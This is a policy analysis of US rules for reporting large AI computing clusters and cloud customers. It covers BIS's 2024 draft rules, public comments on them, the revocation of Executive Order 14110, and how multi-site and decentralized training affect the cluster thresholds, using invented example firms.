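The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, noticed that clusters were missing from BIS's list of topics. It thought that BIS could ask about them under the first two topics, but recommended adding a fifth, on the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters. It suggested asking how many chips of each type a cluster has, how fast the links between them are, how much electricity the cluster uses, what share of its work is training, and who can shut it down in an emergency and how. MIRI mentioned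 a fire at a French data center where it took three hours to cut the power.

Despite the omission, BIS could have asked about clusters, because the list was a minimum and the draft allowed questions on other subjects. BIS also repeated the order's requirements for clusters in its explanation of the rule. But the rule obliged officials to ask these questions only for models. Asking them for clusters would have depended on the order and officials' own judgement, so a later administration could have stopped asking where clusters were without amending the rule.

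The other gap concerns clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or *possessed* a cluster, but the draft changed this to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession". Read literally, the draft would require a company that already owned a cluster to report only if it expanded the cluster or bought another.

There is a good argument that BIS did not intend this. Its explanation still referred to companies that "possess" or "have developed" clusters. BIS also expected companies that had answered the January survey to report only what had changed since, which makes sense if BIS thought it already knew about most existing clusters. Still, a company that had never received the survey could point to the text of the rule, since the text, not the explanation, would have become law.

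The wording would also have caused trouble later, because BIS was supposed to update the thresholds as technology changed. If it had halved the capacity figure to 5 × 10¹⁹ OP/s, the wording would not have covered existing owners of clusters between the old and new figures, since they would not have been coming into possession of them. BIS could have avoided the problem by writing "possessing" instead.

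### What the commenters wanted

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular about the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and how to store the information safely.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the AI industry, but thought computing power was the wrong trigger for reporting. A model trained with little compute can be more capable, and more dangerous, than one trained with a lot. The Center preferred performance-based thresholds, which would also match draft guidelines from the government's own AI Safety Institute.

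BIS wanted six months' notice, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. MIRI agreed that compute was an imperfect measure. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model that had taken 10²⁶ operations with an eighth as many, using a cluster an eighth of the size for the same length of time. But MIRI concluded that BIS should keep the compute thresholds and update them regularly, because no better measure was available.

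The Center's objection is even weaker against the cluster test, because a cluster has computing capacity but no dangerous capabilities to measure. The Center also worried that it is often unclear who owns a model in an open-source project. That is a problem for the questions about parameters, but not for those about clusters, since a hall of 50,000 AI chips always has an owner.

The trade associations focused on how often reports would be due. CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. The Chamber wanted annual reports. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two reports a year and more time to respond.

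Because each notice covers the next six months, filing once a year instead of twice would leave half the year uncovered. If Harrow filed its annual notice in April, decided in May to buy an existing cluster, and took it over in November, BIS would not hear about it until the following April. MIRI thought that anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. It also recommended that companies report major changes of plan promptly, for example within one business week, as did IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from an AI policy institute.

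Two reports a year plus prompt notice of changes would probably have been enough for clusters alone, because large sites usually take a long time to build. But they can fill up quickly, as CoreWeave's site in Denton did.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute, that AI is not an emergency, and that the government was using the Act to gain control over an industry where it lacked clear authority. President George H. W. Bush had voiced a similar worry when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, complaining that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on American business owners and workers.

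Bullock replies that the objection is really about policy. Nothing in the Act limits section 705 to emergencies or to a single survey, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well outside arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. His legal argument seems stronger, although the lack of precedent for permanent reporting left some room for a challenge. He also thought that probably only a company subject to the rule could bring one, and none of the leading AI developers had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

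Safety groups broadly welcomed the proposal, and most wanted more. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, praised the proposal's limited scope and asked for only a few changes. The Future of Life Institute's submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), went furthest, proposing a register of every large collection of advanced chips in the country, down to the individual processor. Data centers would report the types and numbers of their chips, and chip makers would report large sales, so that BIS could compare the two. Eventually, features built into the chips would confirm their locations.

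A register of individual chips would address a weakness in the draft, which relied almost entirely on companies reporting honestly about themselves. But it would go far beyond the location and total capacity that the order required, and SIIA feared that even the narrower draft would have BIS collect more than it could use. Sales reports from chip makers would give BIS much of the benefit for less work, since far fewer companies would have to file them.

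Industry and safety groups mostly agreed on storage. Under the draft, companies would send their notices by ordinary email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email gives no protection once an intruder has access to the inbox, and it pointed to recent breaches of government systems. METR recommended end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, though that would not protect them from hackers.

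A leaked list of the largest clusters' addresses and sizes would give an attacker little new information, since Epoch AI publishes estimates for many of them. Details of how a site is guarded, or which building holds a valuable model's parameters, would be far more useful. MIRI suggested three levels of secrecy, with the locations of parameters and cybersecurity details at the highest, but added that sensitivity should not become an excuse for reporting too little. BIS could also have taken the simpler precaution of keeping the list of sites separate from the answers about security.

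### The revocation and what remained

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that BIS would probably finalise some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The rule was still a proposal, so no company had yet had to file a quarterly report.

Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports, but BIS still had the power to collect them. It had cited both the order and the Defense Production Act as its authority and could have tried to go ahead under the Act alone. The gap in the question topics would then have mattered more, because the requirement to report each cluster's location and capacity had come from the order.

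The rule remained pending for a while. In December 2024, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) listed it among BIS's planned rules. It was still under "Final Rule Stage" in the spring 2025 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). BIS had apparently not withdrawn it, since agencies list withdrawn rules under "completed" actions (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

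The entry is weak evidence that BIS still meant to issue the rule. It was a holdover, and the same part of the agenda included a plan to rescind another Biden-era rule, on AI chip exports. The Commerce Department's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, covers actions completed since the spring 2025 edition, so a formal withdrawal would appear there.

BIS had meant to use the answers to the January 2024 survey as the starting point for the quarterly reports. Those answers remain confidential under the Defense Production Act, even after the revocation.

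## Since January 2024: who reports when the cluster is rented

Harrow Compute was an easy case because one firm owned and ran the machines, but at many large sites the owner and operator are different firms. Suppose that Tilden, a property company, owns the building in Ohio, and Harrow owns the 60,000 B200 chips inside it. Marlow, a cloud provider, leases the machines from Harrow, runs them, and rents the whole cluster for a year to Quill, which develops AI models. All four are invented American firms. At 1.5 × 10²⁰ OP/s, the cluster is above the threshold in Executive Order 14110, so somebody should report it, and which firm has to do so depends on the verb in the rule.

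### Four firms and three verbs

| Firm | "Acquire, develop, or possess" | "Own" | "Operate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilden (landlord) | No | No | No |
| Harrow (owner of the machines) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marlow (cloud operator) | Probably | No | Yes |
| Quill (developer and tenant) | Possibly | No | Probably not |

The wording in the order, "acquire, develop, or possess", is the broadest. Harrow acquired the machines, so it reports. Possession usually means control rather than title, so someone who leases a car possesses it. Marlow's staff decide who enters the machine hall, so Marlow probably reports too. The case that Quill must report is weaker. Even when a provider rents out "bare metal" servers, on which the customer manages all the software, the provider still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues point out. A regulator could argue that a year's exclusive use amounts to possession.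 That reading is strained, but the order's text doesn't rule it out.

If the rule applied to whoever *owns* a cluster, only Harrow would have to report here. Such a rule works less well when several firms own the machines. If two leasing companies each owned half of the chips, each would have 7.5 × 10¹⁹ OP/s at 16-bit precision. Neither would own a large cluster, even though the machines together would still form one. A foreign owner could leave a similar gap if the rule applied only to American firms, because Marlow, the American firm on site, owns none of the machines.

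A rule that applies to whoever *operates* a cluster covers Marlow no matter who paid for the chips. But nobody operates a cluster before it is installed, so the government would lose the early notice that BIS wanted in its September 2024 draft. It can also be unclear who the operator is. If Harrow's technicians replace faulty chips while Marlow's software assigns the computing work, each firm can say that the other is the operator.

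Tilden does not have to report under any of the three verbs as long as the rule applies to machines. If the rule applied to buildings instead, Tilden could be the only one required to report.

Two reports on one cluster do little harm if both give the address, since an official can match them. A missing report is much worse because nobody knows to look for it. A drafter would therefore do better to require both the owner and the operator to report, and let a single report satisfy both duties. Even then, the report might not mention Quill, because Harrow may not know who Marlow's customers are.

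### Declaring machines and identifying customers

A cloud provider like Marlow can face two separate duties: its computing capacity can trigger a duty to declare its own clusters, and a customer can trigger a know-your-customer duty to establish who that customer is and sometimes to report them. If Marlow rented its 60,000 chips to 600 small firms, it would have a cluster to declare but probably no customer worth reporting. Renting 100 chips to a foreign hacker would probably give it a customer to report, but no cluster to declare.

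President Biden based the customer duty on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, rather than on the Defense Production Act. Section 4.2(c) of his order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring American providers to report any foreign person who rents computing power "to train a large AI model" that could help with cyberattacks. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

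The White House also addressed foreign firms that buy computing power from American providers and resell it. A provider must cut off a reseller that does not report such customers to it. Under section 4.2(d), foreign resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, a foreign customer's model counted only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's cluster test. A foreign developer renting 30,000 H100s could pass 10²⁶ operations in about 98 days at 40% utilisation, but its provider would have had nothing to report because the cluster was too small. An American developer that did the same would still have had to report the model.

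### The proposal of January 2024

Commerce published its draft on 29 January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft combined Biden's instructions with those in Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Trump's order was about hackers who rent American servers and had nothing to do with AI.

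That history explains why the draft was so broad. It covered every American provider of "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, with no minimum size and no exception for free trials. Providers would have to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from every prospective customer. They would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. They would have to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

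The draft rule on training runs was narrower and asked for much more. Suppose Quill is a French company and plans to train a very large model on Marlow's machines. Marlow would have to file a report within 15 calendar days, covering:

- who Quill is, who ultimately owns it, how it pays, and where the request came from;
- the estimated number of operations, and the start and end dates of the run;
- the type of AI chip;
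- how Quill protects the finished model's parameters, and any serious thefts or security failures in the past four years.

Marlow couldn't avoid the reporting duty by not asking questions, because BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability and said it would infer that awareness if a provider deliberately avoided the facts. The duty also applied to deals that "could result in" a large training run, which would include almost any rental of 60,000 connected chips. But BIS left the technical definition of a large model to later notices, so a provider could not tell from the draft exactly which runs counted.

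One example in the draft resembles the Ohio site. An American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in a third company's building. The training company must report, but the building's owner does not have to. Tilden would therefore have had nothing to file. Marlow would have had to report if Quill were French, but not if it were American.

BIS estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms would have to comply. The lower figure counts the main providers, and the upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country in case any of them resell computing power. BIS estimated that checking customers would cost all firms together between $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. A range that wide means that the agency did not really know whom it was about to regulate. By contrast, it expected its September draft to cover at most 15 firms.

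### California's duty on operators

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large models, placed duties on anyone who *operates* a computing cluster, a verb the White House order had left out. The bill used the order's figures for network speed and capacity but dropped the co-location condition.

The bill covered, roughly, models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. If a customer used enough computing power to train one, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to do so. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the operator would also have had to be able to shut down any machines the customer was using for training. The state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have asked for the operator's records.

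If the Ohio site were in California, the bill would have placed all of these duties on Marlow. They would have applied whether Quill was French or American, which made the bill much better suited than the federal draft to risks from domestic developers. But Marlow would have had to keep records and send them only if the Attorney General asked. California would have gained no list of clusters, so an Attorney General who had never heard of Marlow would not have known to ask it for records.

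Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047) in September 2024, and the AGORA policy database lists it as defunct.

### From reporting customers to blocking them

The federal draft was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to report foreign training runs. The older order on identifying foreign customers remained in effect, and in March 2026 a presidential notice extended the emergency on which it is based (Federal Register, 2026). Commerce therefore still has a legal basis for making cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but a duty to report large training runs would need a new legal basis.

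By then the debate had moved from reporting customers to barring some of them. Export controls had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese firm could still rent the same chips over the internet. On 26 June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act to address this. According to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The 2024 draft was much stronger, since a provider that failed to report could have faced criminal penalties.

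On 16 November 2026, Commerce went further and issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The ban can work only if providers find out who their customers are, including who is behind a shell company. It therefore pushes providers towards the checks that BIS proposed in 2024, at least for customers who might be restricted. But the government does not learn from blocking a customer where a cluster is, or what an American developer is doing with one.

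### What a provider can find out

Heim and colleagues give the most detailed account of how much Marlow could tell the government about Quill if the law required it. They argue that compute providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do for anti-money-laundering authorities. They describe four roles that providers could play.

As *securers*, providers protect the building, the machines and the network. Heim and colleagues think that providers' usual precautions, along with good practice by customers, will stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. As *record keepers*, providers keep logs of who used which machines and for how long, so that investigators can trace a model to its developer after an accident. As *verifiers*, they check that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they declared.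 As *enforcers*, they can cut a customer off.

A provider could keep detailed records for years and give them to the government only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation. SB 1047 worked roughly like that, while BIS's draft required a report on every large foreign training run.

Providers already have a good deal of the information they would need:

| Information | What it can show | How easily a customer can disguise it |
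|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Upper limit on the compute used | Hardly at all |
| Electricity use, traffic between servers | Whether the job looks like training, and its rough size | Possible, but slows the job |
| Activity inside each chip | A closer count of operations | Possible, but slows the job |
| Code and data | What the customer trained on, which tests it ran | Provider does not normally see this |

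In the first row, Marlow sees only the bill. If Quill rents all 60,000 chips for 60 days, they can perform at most 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second × 5,184,000 seconds, or 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation the figure is 3.1 × 10²⁶. Marlow would know that Quill could have trained a model well above the order's threshold, but not whether it had trained one large model, trained fifty small ones, or used the chips to answer customers' questions.

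The technical data contains signs of what kind of work a customer is doing. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. They interviewed six commercial providers and learned that providers often already collect such data to improve their services. They also cite a study of more than 3,000 jobs in which software identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs a job was using.

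That result is limited because the researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At that rate, a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs would get about 50 wrong. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the technical data, and following up by hand where the two disagree.

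Training has probably become harder to recognise since then. Developers now do more training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from its scores. During the attempts, the machines do much the same work as when they answer users. The researchers had warned that providers would have to keep updating their methods as algorithms changed.

Even with better software, Marlow could not tell from bills, electricity use and network traffic whether Quill trained its model on novels or virus genomes, whether it ran a required safety test, or what the result was. To find out, Marlow would have to read Quill's code and data, which providers promise not to do. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing" might get around this problem by having a sealed part of a chip certify a fact about a job without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had shown that this worked for large training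 runs in ordinary use.

A provider can check a developer's claims about how much compute the developer used, and perhaps what kind of work it did, but this check can't replace the developer's own report on what the model learned or how dangerous it is.

### Developers with their own data centers

All of this depends on there being two separate firms. If Quill bought the building, the machines and Marlow's business, no provider would check on it, and a rule about customers would not cover it. This would be a serious gap, because companies such as Google and Meta train models in their own data centers. It would also favor any developer rich enough to buy its own machines.

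Heim and colleagues therefore want such a developer to count as its own customer. Its computing division would have to keep the same records on its research division as Marlow would keep on Quill. But both divisions have the same boss, who gains nothing from an honest report. The researchers suggest spot checks, inspections by the regulator and protection for whistleblowers. They have the same worry about close partnerships between providers and developers.

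The duty to declare a cluster avoids this problem because it depends on the machines rather than a contract. Quill would have to report 60,000 chips whether it rented or owned them.

### One developer, several providers

Large developers often rent from more than one firm. OpenAI has used Oracle's chips at Abilene and Microsoft's chips through a partnership that Heim and colleagues note. They also list Anthropic, which uses Lake Mariner, as a partner of both Amazon and Google.

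Each provider sees only the computing that a customer does on that provider's chips. Oracle can measure how many of its chips OpenAI uses at Abilene, for how long, and how much electricity they draw, but it has no such figures for chips that OpenAI rents from other providers. If a training run stopped at Abilene, Oracle could not tell from its own records whether OpenAI had finished training the model or moved the run to another provider's machines.

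A developer could avoid a threshold by splitting a training run between providers. Suppose Quill rents 10,000 B200s from Marlow for 90 days, then copies its half-trained model to a second provider and trains it on another 10,000 for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, each provider supplies 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the order's threshold of 10²⁶, although the finished model has taken 1.6 × 10²⁶. Neither cluster would have to be reported for its size, since 10,000 of these chips reach only a quarter of the 10²⁰ OP/s threshold at 16-bit precision.

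Banks call this trick *structuring*. Heim and colleagues propose that providers record the speed of the machines a customer rents as well as the total number of operations. Quill's rented machines would have reached 10²⁶ operations in 116 days, so a 90-day rental ought to look suspicious. Providers also measure the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and a very large upload on the first day would be another clue.

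A cruder remedy is to count the operations the chips could have performed at their rated peak. Each rental would then count as 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and both providers would have to report Quill. Providers would also have to report more customers who never came near the threshold.

Heim and colleagues are not very worried about structuring. They argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay below a well-chosen threshold. Few firms can supply computing power on that scale. But this holds only for a training run about ten times the size of the threshold. A smaller run can be split among fewer providers, and Quill needed just two.

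The better answer is for someone to add up the shares. Providers could exchange information about their customers, but because they are competitors, this may raise antitrust problems. A government that received a report from each provider could add up the shares itself. The reports would have to name each customer's ultimate owner, because Quill could sign one contract in its own name and another through a subsidiary.

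### Privacy, competition and customers who leave

Customers may reasonably dislike having a provider watch their work for a government. Heim and colleagues reply that very few customers would be affected, nearly all of them large companies, and that privacy laws such as Europe's mainly protect individuals. They estimate that a developer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 34% utilisation. At the chip's 16-bit rating, 38,000 would be enough, but very few customers would use even that many. The provider would look at bills and electricity use, not customers' files.

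This argument supports their own plan well but BIS's poorly, because the January 2024 draft required identity checks on every foreign customer, including a student renting one small server. Heim and colleagues decline to defend that requirement, and cite a presidential advisory committee's criticism that such checks would do little against hackers and would raise privacy problems. Some commenters on a 2021 notice had also told BIS that skilled hackers would evade the checks.

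Large companies also have secrets to protect, such as the size and timing of a training run, and some of the biggest cloud providers compete with their own customers. When Anthropic rents from Google, a rule that makes Google study its customers' workloads more closely also lets Google learn more about a rival. A rule could limit who inside the provider may see the records, as BIS's draft did for identity records. It might be better for the developer to report the most sensitive details directly to the government.

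The effect on small providers depends on how many of them the rule covers. BIS estimated that writing an identification program would take a manager 80 hours and cost $9,440, and that checking new customers would cost between $3,900 and $39,000 a year. These costs are negligible for a firm with a billion dollars' worth of chips, but they could lead a small reseller to leave the business. Nearly all the resellers counted in BIS's upper estimate were small. BIS offered to let American resellers adopt a larger provider's program, but a minimum size, like the one in SB 1047, would have been a simpler solution.

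The threat that customers will go abroad is harder to answer. Commenters told BIS in 2021 that foreign customers might switch to foreign providers. Those customers might not even have to change brands, because BIS's draft excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Heim and colleagues accept that a country acting alone could lose both business and oversight, and that the riskiest projects would be the most likely to leave. They want governments to agree on common rules, as governments have on money laundering, and suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that join. They also warn that restricting sales could hurt American chip makers and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making chips.

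A duty to declare clusters gives customers much less reason to leave, because it requires nothing of them. The owner might still prefer to build its next cluster in another country, but it is unlikely to move 60,000 chips out of Ohio to avoid reporting an address and a number to the government.

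## Since 2024: clusters spread over several buildings or sites

The 60,000 chips in Ohio fairly clearly form one cluster, because they are all in one building. It is much less clear what counts as one cluster when a developer trains a model in several places at once. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several neighbouring data center buildings. In May 2025 NVIDIA tested a method for training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Both examples appear in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025).

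### Why developers divide the work

Clusters are spread over several sites mainly because of electricity. If trends continue, Epoch AI expects the largest training clusters to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than any American power plant can produce. A request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Smaller sites can use spare capacity at existing power plants. Epoch AI found 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, including one in Maryland that produces only 2% of its potential output in a year.

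Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives limited power and space as reasons for linking its new data center near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Chips within a site can exchange data at 800 Gbit/s, but Microsoft's technical account gives no speed for the link between the sites and no results from a model trained on both.

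Dividing a cluster across sites adds long links that can break, makes the software more complicated, and requires permits in each state a cable crosses. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites as large as they can, and to rely on linked sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

### What the sites exchange, and how often

The simplest approach extends data parallelism, which engineers already use within a site, by giving each site its own copy of the model. After every batch of data, the sites average their gradients, the lists of numbers used to adjust the model's parameters.

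Epoch AI calculated the network capacity needed to train a model with 72 trillion parameters at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, so the sites must exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second to keep the delay to about 5%. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link of 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, could send them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal would need another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fibre. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. It assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating the machines inside each site.

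Other methods need far less network capacity because the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H. It then sends an update, the difference between its parameters at the start and end of those steps. With M sites, the average update is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_m is site m's version at the end. A central computer uses Δ to adjust the shared model and sends the result back to every site. If H is 24, the sites exchange about a twenty-fourth as much data as they would if they synchronised after every step.

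The original method still made fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes most of the waiting. Each group of chips keeps training while it sends one piece of the model at a time. The central computer combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. The researchers also shortened the numbers in the updates from 16 bits to 4 with almost no harm, but at 2 bits the model's validation loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by 32%.

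The new method needs far less bandwidth between data centers. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across two data centers with one-second steps, conventional training needed a 113 Gbit/s link to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.49 Gbit/s.

Google researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, according to Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), Google's announcement of the work. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one place. Conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning such a run would arrange for faster links.

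The resulting models seem about as good as conventionally trained ones. A 9-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on tests with images, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for a conventionally trained model of the same size. But these models are small. The team's 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² operations by the usual formula, less than 1/3,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110.

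The approach may work at larger scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for governance, cites evidence that DiLoCo becomes more effective as models grow. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a variant for models above 100 billion parameters.

Training can also tolerate imperfect links between sites. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites exchanging updates over long-distance fibre. On a very small model, 5 bits per number were enough, and a site could miss 2% of the rounds with little effect. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated 1 bit per number early in training. This doesn't contradict Google's bad result at 2 bits, because Reddy's language model was far from fully trained, and the same 1-bit code failed on the smaller model.

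### Three layouts and the two federal tests

Here are three invented layouts, each with 48,000 B200 chips and a total capacity of 1.2 × 10²⁰ OP/s at 16-bit precision:

- **One hall.** All the chips are in one room, on a network of 400 Gbit/s links.
- **One campus.** Two neighbouring buildings hold 6 × 10¹⁹ OP/s each, and 400 Gbit/s links run within and between them.
- **Two distant sites.** A building in Ohio and another in Georgia hold 6 × 10¹⁹ OP/s each, with the same fast network inside each building and long-distance fibre between them.

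The interim test in the 2023 order applied only to machines in a single data center. The 2024 proposal dropped that requirement and defined a cluster only by its network and its computing capacity.

| Layout | Single-data-center test (2023) | Network-only test (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| One hall | Reportable | Reportable |
| One campus | Depends on whether two buildings are one data center | Reportable |
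| Two distant sites | Not reportable | Depends on the link between them |

The distant sites are not reportable under the single-data-center test because neither reaches 10²⁰ OP/s alone. Under the network-only test, whether they are reportable depends on how the developer trains. Conventional training of a large model would need a link well above 300 Gbit/s, so the two sites would probably form one reportable cluster. With a link like those in Google's experiment, at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, they would be two clusters, each below the threshold. A larger model needs a faster link, but probably not one fast enough to make the sites a single cluster. If the required speed grows in proportion to model size, a model about the size of Beam, a hundred times larger than the one in Google's simulation, would need roughly 50 Gbit/s between two sites.

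BIS's test is therefore a good guide to which sites can train together by conventional methods, but a poor one once other methods are included. The same problem could arise within a single building. Google's method also copes better with broken chips, so a company might have reason to use it there and connect the groups of chips with a slower network.

Spreading a cluster over several sites matters much less for the very largest clusters, because each site is still huge. The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan has 300 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 chips, or roughly 2.8 × 10²⁰ OP/s at 16-bit precision. Every site would therefore be above the capacity threshold on its own. A government using the single-data-center test would receive 23 reports, but would not learn from them that the sites were being used for one model.

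Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to keep track of who trains the leading models. It warns that a shift to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, could make this harder. Epoch AI notes that developers can spread those attempts over many machines more easily than pretraining.

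### How fast is a link?

BIS did not explain how to measure the 300 Gbit/s. Suppose two pairs of optical fibres connect Ohio and Georgia, and each pair carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, the equipment that Epoch AI assumes. With four chips to a server, each site has 6,000 servers. The speed of the link could then be:

- 102,400 Gbit/s between the sites;
- 51,200 Gbit/s per cable, counting each pair of fibres as one cable;
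- 17 Gbit/s per machine, if all the servers at a site share the connection equally.

The sites are one cluster on the first two counts and separate clusters on the third. "Per machine" could also mean the speed of a server's own network port. In the racks Epoch AI describes, each port runs at 400 Gbit/s, which would again make the sites one cluster.

The draft refers to machines "transitively connected" by fast networking, which suggests checking each link in the chain separately and so favours measuring speed per cable. This would also be easiest for owners, since the speed of a cable's equipment is on the invoice. But each machine's share of the connection is a better indicator of whether two sites can work closely together, because a single cable that is fast enough for a few servers would give 6,000 servers very little each.

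It is also unclear whether long-distance fibre meets the rule's networking requirement. The text in the Federal Register requires "data center networking", while BIS's request for comments has only "networking". An owner could argue that a cable between two states doesn't qualify under the first wording, however fast it is. Engineers' usage doesn't settle the matter. Google uses "data-center network" in its paper for the connections between its groups of chips, but in its announcement it calls the links between regions "wide-area networking".

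BIS could have resolved most of this by specifying which speed to add up and whether links between sites count. But even a clear speed test would miss sites that train together over slow links.

### Other ways to define the unit

Lawmakers could ignore the network and add up everything one company owns, count all the sites that take part in one training run, or count chips, but each approach has gaps.

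| Unit | What it adds to the federal tests | What it wrongly includes | Who knows enough to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capacity under one owner | Distant sites, whatever the link | Small sites that never work together | The owner |
| All sites used for one run | Sites with different owners | Small contributors to a shared project | The developer |
| A count of chips | Chips in storage or on slow networks | Chips doing unrelated work | The owner, and partly the chip maker |

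**One owner.** This unit would make all three layouts reportable, provided the distant sites have the same owner. It is also easy to apply, since a company can list its own machines without knowing what its customers do with them. But a firm with 20 sites of 6 × 10¹⁸ OP/s each, placed near its users to answer their questions quickly, would reach the same total of 1.2 × 10²⁰ OP/s and have to report a large cluster, even though the sites do not operate as one. A rule based on ownership would also miss a developer who rents one site from each of two firms.

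**One training run** is the most accurate unit for finding machines that actually work together. But there is nothing to report until someone plans a run, so an idle cluster would go unreported. The set of machines can also change during the run. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated chips that become free at certain times of day, raising the number of groups from four to as many as 16. Training took 62% of the usual time. The developer would know which sites had taken part, but the owner of a site that joined for a few nights might not know what the run was.

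A rule like this could also treat thousands of home computers in a volunteer project as one cluster with no obvious owner. This is a minor problem for now. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that decentralized training is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely to match the leading developers' computing power this decade.

A count of chips includes those that aren't networked together, and a government could check it against chip makers' sales records. But it treats old and new chips alike, even though a Rubin chip is about four times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. A threshold of 50,000 chips would therefore exempt much more computing power each time NVIDIA released a faster chip.

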